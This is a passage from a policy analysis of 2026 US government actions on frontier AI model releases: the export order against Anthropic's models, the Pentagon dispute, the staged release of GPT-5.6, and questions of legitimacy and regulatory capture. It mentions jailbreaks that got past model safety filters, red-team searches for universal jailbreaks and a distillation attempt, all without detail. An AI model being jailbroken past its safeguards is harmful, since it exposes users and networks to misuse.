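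Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption under section 734.7 of the export rules, which excludes widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it seems weaker than the one about release. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never published the software, and it made Mythos 5 available only to selected partners. A judge might also see a contradiction between claiming that the software was widely disseminated and Anthropic's own position that users never received it.

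### The best case for Commerce

The government's strongest argument is that some of the model's answers could themselves be "technology" under the export rules. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that if the term means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the rules already cover some tools for cyberattacks, then an answer explaining how to build such a tool could qualify. The user plainly receives that answer, so it has been released. Commerce could then defend the blanket ban as a precaution, since nobody can predict which question will get a dangerous answer through the filters.

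This would make the legality of the order depend partly on how well Fable's safeguards worked, which the two sides disagreed about. Lutnick also did not write the letter this way, since he required a licence for the models and did not mention particular kinds of answers. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model hasn't yet given are only potential access.

Commerce could also argue from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If enough questions can reproduce much of a model abroad, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. The exclusion of object code weakens this argument, because object code can be reverse engineered and the rules tolerate that similar risk. The argument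 would also support limits on bulk use better than a ban on all foreigners, because a single customer's question has little in common with millions of automated queries from a competitor.

The letter was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case for export controls. But a rule limited to those employees would not have affected public access, and it might have shut out some of the people who could repair the safeguards. The letter also restricted ordinary users' access to the model. The government's argument for that was weak, though it had a reasonable argument about some of the model's answers.

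### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The second argument was sensible, because it is one of the few challenges that the Act allows.

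Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once Anthropic had restored access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that. Similarly, Ron Fouchier could not challenge the export licence for his bird flu paper in the Netherlands because he had already received it. A government that lifts an order within weeks can avoid a ruling on its power to issue it and remain free to issue another.

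### The dispute with the Pentagon

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. In July 2025 the company had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contract forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic believed the model could not yet do reliably. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

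Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won its San Francisco case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The law she applied, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Its author, Under Secretary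 Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason he saw more risk. Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here".

The memo had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic showed it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, since a company so essential that the state must compel its services is unlikely to sabotage them.

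On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. By two votes to one, the judges found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company said it was considering further review.

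The two rulings conflict less than they appear to from the headlines. Lin accepted that the military may choose its own suppliers, and an army has reason to avoid a supplier that might object to how its product is used. She objected to penalties that went much further, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Whether the June letter was retaliation

Several facts suggest that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. Hegseth welcomed the June letter, writing of the company's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. No one had ordered OpenAI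 to withdraw GPT-5.5, although UK AISI had jailbroken it and could not verify the fix. Just Security observed that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic.

Other facts suggest a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. By the government's account, officials asked for a fix before they issued an order. The administration had also been working with Anthropic for weeks. It discussed collaboration on Mythos with the company in April, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had dealt with the reported technique, which is a short time if the aim was to punish the company. GPT-5.5 is also an imperfect comparison, because the model behind Fable 5's filters was stronger.

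The evidence fits a frightened government acting in haste at least as well as it fits revenge. Hostility could still have made officials less patient with a refusal. Lin could judge the motives behind the February ban because the government had to hand over its memo and other records, and Anthropic could add its own emails. Nobody has had to produce similar records about the June letter. Lutnick could have removed much of the suspicion by giving his reasons.

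### What a refusal can cost

The order was backed by criminal penalties, whereas a company can ignore CAISI's testing agreements or METR's reviews. But Congress wrote the export statute to control what leaves the country, and no legislature had decided that Commerce should choose which AI models the public may use. By applying a general law in this way, the department gained much the same power as a licensing agency, without the published standards such an agency normally has.

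| Question | Answer for the June 2026 letter |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | The Commerce Secretary, through BIS |
| What triggers action? | On paper, a risk that foreign military intelligence will get the model; in practice, a reported jailbreak |
| What can the outsider ask? | A licence before any foreign national gets access, which led to a complete shutdown |
| What follows a refusal? | Criminal and civil penalties |
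| Who can review the decision? | Commerce itself; a court could ask whether it exceeded its powers, but none has ruled |

Anthropic objected to the standard and the process, not to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for officials to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop every developer from releasing any model.

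The order also weakened allied countries' cyber defences by suddenly cutting off their access to the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that excessive controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own alternatives, as critics of the encryption rules argued in the 1990s. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a milder option, because the United States had no standard process for judging such a flaw and no proportionate remedy for it.

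Other developers could conclude from the episode that declining a voluntary review is risky. If the government's account is right, Anthropic turned down an informal request and within days lost the use of its best models everywhere. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

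## The request to stage the release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to give its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of customers before releasing it to everyone else. The Commerce Department's letter had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline two weeks earlier, but the public was already using that model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described the OpenAI case as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and it released the model to the public 13 days after the limited preview began.

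### How the request reached OpenAI

For about a month, OpenAI had been showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the launch but, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), did not expect the government to approve customers one by one.

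The request came from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff about the plan for a limited preview. He also spoke that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Gizmodo's *The government boot is coming down on AI* reported that Lutnick advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. OpenAI started the preview on 26 June, and it is unclear whether every agency had agreed by then.

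About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government names, and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). A White House official said the administration had approved OpenAI's list except for a few entities outside the United States, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users*. Individual users could not apply.

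OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most powerful of the three versions, describes a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Information reported that Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions on 9 July. It also began opening the preview to customers worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The general release went ahead as planned.

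The 13 days only roughly measure how long the request delayed the release, because OpenAI gave no original launch date in its announcement. OpenAI also gave a second reason for a phased release, that tests can't capture every way someone might use the model. It might therefore have held a short preview without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, but it would have picked the customers itself.

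### What was tested in the 13 days

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Axios did not report which tests CAISI ran or what it found. On the day of the release, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but he did not detail them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders can't judge from these reports whether the changes made the model safer.

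OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn how often its safeguards would interrupt legitimate work, such as a programmer checking code for flaws. The safeguards can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Before the preview, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Human experts were to keep attacking the safeguards for another two weeks.

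### "Mythos-like", but below "Critical"

A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In a CNN report carried by CP24, *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026), a source said that both OpenAI and the administration viewed the model as "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6's hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks on how many attacks someone can carry out. A Critical model could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks for them without human help. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, in campaigns that lasted several days. The model found real flaws and built parts of attacks,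 but it never completed a full attack.

These two judgements are compatible because OpenAI measured the model against a fixed definition, whereas officials compared it with another company's model that already worried them. But "Mythos-like" is a poor standard for a developer to plan around, because officials never published how close to Mythos a model has to be to count.

Outside tests gave mixed results on how much had changed since GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April without any such request. GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But Irregular, a security company that tests models, found GPT-5.6 Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. In Irregular's hardest set of tests, which uses current commercial products, the new model solved 19 of 197 challenges. It found serious, previously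 unknown flaws, but GPT-5.5 had also found the worst of them.

UK AISI's result justifies some caution, because it suggests that a model on the open market could soon attack small, poorly defended networks fairly reliably once someone had got it inside. But the institute had already warned in April that GPT-5.5 might be able to do this, so the government probably treated the two models differently as much because of the alarm over Mythos as because of the test scores.

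### Whether the government approved the release

When news outlets reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and said decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing, and described the tests and meetings as voluntary.

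This is legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But a White House official told the Post that the administration had excluded some foreign entities from the customer list, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI alone deciding the scope of the release. Smillie also reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light.

OpenAI complied but publicly criticized the arrangement. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", though it called the preview the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It hoped to agree on a repeatable process with the administration, which had not yet finished its framework for 30-day reviews. Altman wrote on X that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". After the release he was more positive, saying that he supported government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and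 quick" and that he expected the next launch to go more smoothly.

### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have dealt with informal government pressure mainly in cases about speech. Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for officials pressing a private party to do something the officials could not, or did not, order. Three Supreme Court decisions set out most of the law.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found that a Rhode Island commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though it could not ban a book or punish anyone. The commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. Reason's *The Supreme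 Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) summarises the principle that suggestions cross the line from persuasion to coercion when they amount to commands.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, who had urged insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA claimed that she had privately offered to be lenient about one insurer's other violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use their office to coerce others into suppressing the group's speech.

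The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the context would take the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's authority, the wording and tone, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to consequences, but no single factor decides the case. According to Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, lower courts had long been deeply divided over which kinds of pressure count as informal censorship, and *Vullo* should end that division.

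The third case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), shows how hard such claims are to bring. Two states and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an order against the officials, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs could not show that government pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals, or that it was likely to harm them again.

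### The four factors applied to GPT-5.6

The evidence about the officials' authority favours a finding of coercion. The two White House offices that made the request coordinate policy and cannot fine a company or refuse it a licence, but that would not protect the government in court, because the Rhode Island commission had no such power either. Lutnick's part is more significant because his department runs export controls and he had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman.

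The wording is much harder to judge, because the government has not published its request and nobody has released notes of the call. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) cites sources who said that Lutnick called Altman "to warn him" against a public release without approval, while Gizmodo used the word "advising". The reports don't show whether Lutnick warned Altman about hackers, which would be persuasion, or about what Commerce might do, which would be close to a threat. Altman later called the talks a "collaborative back and forth".

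Altman probably had Anthropic in mind. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reports a source's claim that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, OpenAI had reason to think that government approval would not protect a model from a later order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared the threat of unexplained export controls to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab. But OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened, and it had been cooperating before the Fable order, which suggests that it would have accepted some limits anyway.

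None of these reports describes an official telling OpenAI what would happen if it refused. A court can find a threat even if an official never states one, particularly when officials have just used the power in question. Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools" came after the release, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI understood in June.

These facts make an implied threat plausible but don't prove one. A court would want to know whether Lutnick mentioned export controls, and what officials would have done if OpenAI had given access to a customer they had removed from the list. Those answers might make the case easy to decide, but it could go either way until they are known.

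### Whether releasing a model is speech

Even a clear threat would break the rule in *Vullo* only if it was aimed at speech. *Junger v. Daley* held that source code is protected speech, but that helps OpenAI only a little, because the company was selling access to a model on its own servers, much as other companies sell access to software, and was not publishing code.

A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the model's answers are speech, that the company makes expressive choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way, and that users have a right to receive what it writes. The government could reply that it was worried about what the model does, and that breaking into a network does not express an opinion. Courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's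 output was speech.

The government's purpose also matters. In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, pressured AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE, a free-speech group, pointed out that Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in *Murthy*. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) that *Vullo* gave the companies a strong legal position. Bailey was objecting to a political opinion, but officials gave hacking ability as their reason for limiting GPT-5.6, and there is no sign that they objected to any view it expressed. A court that accepted this reason might treat the request as a limit on what a product can do, even if it thought some of the model's answers were speech.

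OpenAI was also unlikely to sue officials whose goodwill it wanted for its next launch. A customer left off the list could have shown more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* that the government caused the restriction, because OpenAI had said so publicly. But the restriction would have ended before a judge could hear the case. If releasing a model is not speech, a plaintiff would have to argue that officials had exceeded their authority, and the officials could respond that they had only made a request.

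| Question | Answer for the GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Two White House offices made the request, and the Commerce Secretary followed it up |
| What triggers action? | "Mythos-like" hacking ability, without a published threshold |
| What can the outsider ask? | A limited preview, a say over each customer, and more testing |
| What follows a refusal? | Nothing officials have stated, though Commerce had just used export controls on Anthropic |
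| Who can review the decision? | No formal appeal; a court could ask whether officials coerced the company, if someone had standing to sue |

### What the delay gained and cost

The best argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a head start. A company that makes widely used software could spend the 13 days using GPT-5.6 to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers got the same tool. Everyone who installed the fixes would benefit, including people without access to the model. The size of this benefit depends on which customers had early access. OpenAI had not named any of them when the preview began, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report. Thirteen days is also a short time for large organisations to install fixes, even when the software maker writes them quickly.

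OpenAI argued that broad access is a safety measure. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and the company warned that this advantage could shrink as models improve. OpenAI had a commercial interest in broad access, but its argument has some merit. Each week of restricted access left most network defenders, such as those at a hospital or small software firm outside the preview, without the new model. Giving more defenders access would have helped them, though each addition would also have raised the risk of a leak or misuse.

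Foreign customers had particular reason to be unhappy. Asked on 26 June about access outside the United States, Altman said he was "working hard for worldwide". Britain's AI minister said that UK AISI had access, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. That helped the institute with its testing but did not help a British bank that wanted to check its own systems. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told the magazine that many companies had already prepared to switch to Chinese open-weight models in case of further disruption. These models were six to ten months behind the American ones, but US officials could not withdraw access to them.

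Smaller American firms were at a disadvantage too. OpenAI drew up the list, which had only about 20 places, so a start-up had little chance of getting on it. A large company on the list could spend nearly two weeks building on a model its smaller competitors couldn't buy.

The main drawback for OpenAI was the delay. Developers recover much of what they spend on training in the first few months after a release, while their model is still ahead of its rivals. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, warned that every week of delay shortens that period, though he had just announced he was joining OpenAI. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week of the general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

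OpenAI may have gained some protection from blame in return. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* pointed out that a company is harder to blame for a model that the government helped to release. That protection would matter most after a serious attack, when officials who had tested GPT-5.6 and vetted its first customers would have to explain their own part in the launch.

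## Legitimacy and capture across the cases

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the request of officials who claimed no legal power to require the delay, and Anthropic obeyed an order whose legal basis is doubtful. Both companies complied, so the officials had power in practice, but that doesn't settle whether they were entitled to it or whose interests they served by using it. Those two questions apply to all eight cases.

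| Case | Who may act? | What triggers action? | What can the outsider ask? | What follows a refusal? | Who can review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, 1990s | State Department, then Commerce | An entry on a published list | A licence, often only for weak keys | Criminal penalties | The agency itself; courts on constitutional claims |
| Bird flu papers | US health department, on a board's advice | A judgement that publication would do more harm than good | Omission of the methods | No legal penalty | No formal appeal; the board reconsidered |
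| Testing agreements | CAISI and UK AISI | Usually an upcoming launch | Access and fixes | No legal penalty | Nothing binding to appeal |
| Invited evaluators | A group the company chose | An invitation | Evidence, changes or delay, as advice | At most a critical report | Nothing binding to appeal |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Directors of the nonprofit | Any safety concern | Safeguards, a delay or a halt | Breach of contract | No published appeal |
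| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director and other officials | A company's submission and a classified threshold | Up to 30 days' access and a say over partners | No penalty under the order | No appeal |
| Letter to Anthropic | Commerce Secretary | A reported jailbreak | A licence for every foreign user | Criminal and civil penalties | Commerce; courts on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6 request | White House offices and Commerce Secretary | "Mythos-like" ability | A limited preview with vetted customers | Nothing stated | No formal appeal |

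A company needs a way to appeal when refusing a demand would have serious consequences. It doesn't need one against CAISI or METR, because it can ignore them. Refusing did have serious consequences for Anthropic, which could only negotiate with the department that had issued the order or sue on narrow grounds. OpenAI couldn't work out what would happen if it refused, because officials had named no penalty, and it had no formal decision to challenge.

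*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) states that at most laboratories an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". That is true of the testing institutes and invited evaluators, but Commerce had stopped two models four months earlier, and the official with that power gave no reasons. The groups that publish their findings could only advise.

### Six tests of legitimacy

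A power is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it even when a decision goes against them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from results that solve their problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability.

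These ideas translate into six tests for an outside power over releases:

- Legal authority: did a legislature grant the power, or did the company agree to it? (input)
- Published criteria: could a developer have known beforehand what would trigger action? (throughput)
- Stated reasons: did the outsider explain the decision? (throughput)
- Equal treatment: would a competitor with a similar model have faced the same demand? (throughput)
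- Appeal: can someone else correct a mistake? (throughput)
- Competence: does the outsider know enough to decide well? (output)

Schmidt argues that a fair process rarely makes the public accept bad results, but that a biased or incompetent one damages trust even when the results are good. If she is right, officials who correctly hold back a dangerous model still lose credibility if they do it in secret.

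Most of the cases pass the test of legal authority. The testing institutes, the invited evaluators and OpenAI's committee act by agreement, and encryption licensing had a basis in law, though courts disagreed about applying it to source code. The health department openly called its bird flu request non-binding. The letter to Anthropic is doubtful because Commerce stretched a law about exports to cover the use of a hosted model. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says that the 2026 review framework has no legal authority of any kind. That claim is too strong if companies are really free to decline, since officials can make requests without a statute. Whether the GPT-5.6 request passes also depends on whether the company was really free to decline.

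Only encryption licensing comes close to meeting the test for published criteria, because exporters could look up their product on a list. Equal treatment is rarer in 2026 than it was under that system. Meta launched a model without a testing agreement, and Commerce acted against Fable 5 but not against GPT-5.5.

The bird flu board did best at giving reasons, since it published both its arguments and the dissenters' objections. METR explains its conclusions as far as redactions allow, but OpenAI's committee has not explained the delays it requested. On competence, the institutes, METR and the board all have real expertise. The NSA surely knows hacking, but nobody outside the agency can check its benchmark. The letter to Anthropic is harder to judge on competence because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's own researchers thought highly of the safeguards.

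Informality alone doesn't explain why the US interventions of 2026 score badly. The bird flu request was also informal, with no set criteria or formal appeal, but officials put it in writing, gave reasons, and publicly changed their minds when better evidence arrived.

### When risk moves faster than legislation

The best defence of informal power is that a government can't wait years for a law while models become dangerous within months. It depends on four claims:

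1. Dangerous abilities can appear faster than legislators respond.
2. Waiting would allow serious harm that nobody could undo.
3. Informal action reduces that harm.
4. Officials had no more accountable way to act in time.

There is strong evidence that AI advances faster than legislatures act. GPT-5.6 came out about two months after GPT-5.5 and did far better in UK AISI's simulated network attack. In September, Axios reported that Congress had not passed a law defining what counts as an AI incident or who should investigate one. But legislators can grant general powers in advance. The EU's 2024 AI Act, for example, lets the Commission recall models that did not exist when the Act was passed.

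The claim about irreversible harm is strongest for open-weight models. It is weaker for hosted models, which can be switched off, although switching one off would not recover records already stolen from a hospital. Yet US officials intervened against two companies' hosted models and reportedly left open models out of their framework.

There is little public evidence on whether the interventions worked. Nobody has published what the customers in the GPT-5.6 preview fixed during their early access, and the order against Fable 5 took the model away from both attackers and defenders.

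The claim that officials had no better option is the weakest. Lutnick could have added his reasons and an expiry date to the letter in perhaps a few hours. Even the Center for American Progress, a fierce critic, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But while the speed of AI can justify a first intervention, it doesn't justify the lack of rules for the next one. An emergency can excuse a missing procedure for days or weeks, but it can't explain why the government was still withholding the whole framework at the end of October.

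### Whether the US steps amount to licensing

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step in 2026 created a licensing regime. It argues that the steps together did, because officials now control the things a licensing agency would control:

1. the standard a model must meet;
2. who gets the model early;
3. when the public gets it;
4. what happens to a company that doesn't cooperate.

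There is least evidence about the standard a model must meet, because no pass mark is publicly known. One person who knew the framework told Axios that its definition of a frontier model amounted to "you know what I mean".

Control over early access is much better documented. In October a lawsuit required the Office of the National Cyber Director to produce an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of them, nearly all emails to AI developers, identify partners whom officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6's preview, and the latest from 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners ten weeks after that model's general release. The index doesn't name the developers or show whether officials rejected anyone. But the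 government describes the names as coming from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed partners and officials approved them.

Sam Altman wrote on the day of the preview that GPT-5.6 was launching this way "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The government's request therefore did hold back a public release, and OpenAI would not otherwise have chosen a preview. If Anthropic did turn down a request before Fable 5 was shut down, that shutdown is the obvious example of what can happen to a company that does not cooperate.

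The White House replies that participation is voluntary, and no developer is publicly known to have suffered merely for skipping the 30-day review. Meta released Muse Spark without a testing agreement and received emails but no order. But that was in April, before the letter to Anthropic changed what developers might expect. Mondaq's legal note *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that the risk of national security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

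Defenders can also point out that each intervention lasted less than three weeks and that all these models were eventually released. The short delays limit the harm, but a licence is defined by who decides, and encryption exporters still count a 30-day wait as part of a licensing system. Eventual release is also consistent with licensing, since most licensing agencies approve most applications. Anthropic got Fable 5 back only after adding a filter and promising the government early access to future models.

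"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, but it has not yet been shown to describe the whole American industry. Developers of open models seem to fall outside the system, and outsiders don't know what would happen to a large company that launched a powerful closed model without telling the government. The best evidence against the claim would be a company that did so without consequences.

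### What counts as capture

Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought firms with political power would use it above all to keep newcomers out. One of his examples is trucking, which was taking business from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to carrying 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed twice as much if they served only one.

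Stigler's idea is easy to overuse because almost any rule benefits some company. Carpenter and Moss (2013) define capture more strictly. In their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it could have been, from strong capture, which makes the public worse off than it would be without the rule.

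Carpenter suggests in ProMarket measuring the public interest by what a statute was meant to achieve. That works for an agency with a clear legal mission, but not for the GPT-5.6 request, because Congress never said what such a request should accomplish. Informal channels therefore make capture harder to prove as well as easier to attempt.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups other than industry can also distort a review. Politicians, security agencies and dependent evaluators can all do so, and the same demand for evidence of intent and effect should apply to them.

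### Large developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the 2026 framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In August, officials showed the finished text to invited companies but didn't let them photograph it. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out.

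On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group that rarely agrees with it. They accepted that officials might keep some parts secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The White House had said in August that it was talking to "many more" firms than the three that commented on the draft.

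People with a stake in the industry lobbied against the 90-day draft and got 30 days instead, which is good evidence of influence. Calling it capture would also require showing that the shorter period harmed the public, which is disputed. The exemption for open models spares big companies' competitors a review, so it also doesn't fit a simple story of big companies shutting out small ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes a subtler worry, that customers will prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". Some open-weight developers didn't know whether they could submit a model.

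Stigler noticed that open politics can help small firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms had political influence beyond their size. Small AI developers can hardly use such influence to change a text they haven't seen. Comparing the draft, the companies' edits and the final version would show who gained what, but none of them is public.

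### Politicians

The strongest evidence of political retaliation concerns government purchasing. In August, Judge Lin found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech by banning the company's products. Nobody has shown that the same motive was behind the June export letter.

There is no evidence of favouritism in release decisions. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a president delays one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. The present arrangement would make that easy to do and hard to detect.

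Some critics expect officials to start asking for changes in what models say. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, points to China, where companies first had to register algorithms and regulators later withheld approval until models fitted "core socialist values". He fears that an American official who now asks for protection against hacking could later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. China's government controls speech in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the United States would follow. Still, the administration has already shown an interest in what models say by issuing an order against "woke AI", though there is no sign that it has made a release depend on what a model says.

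### Security agencies that want the model

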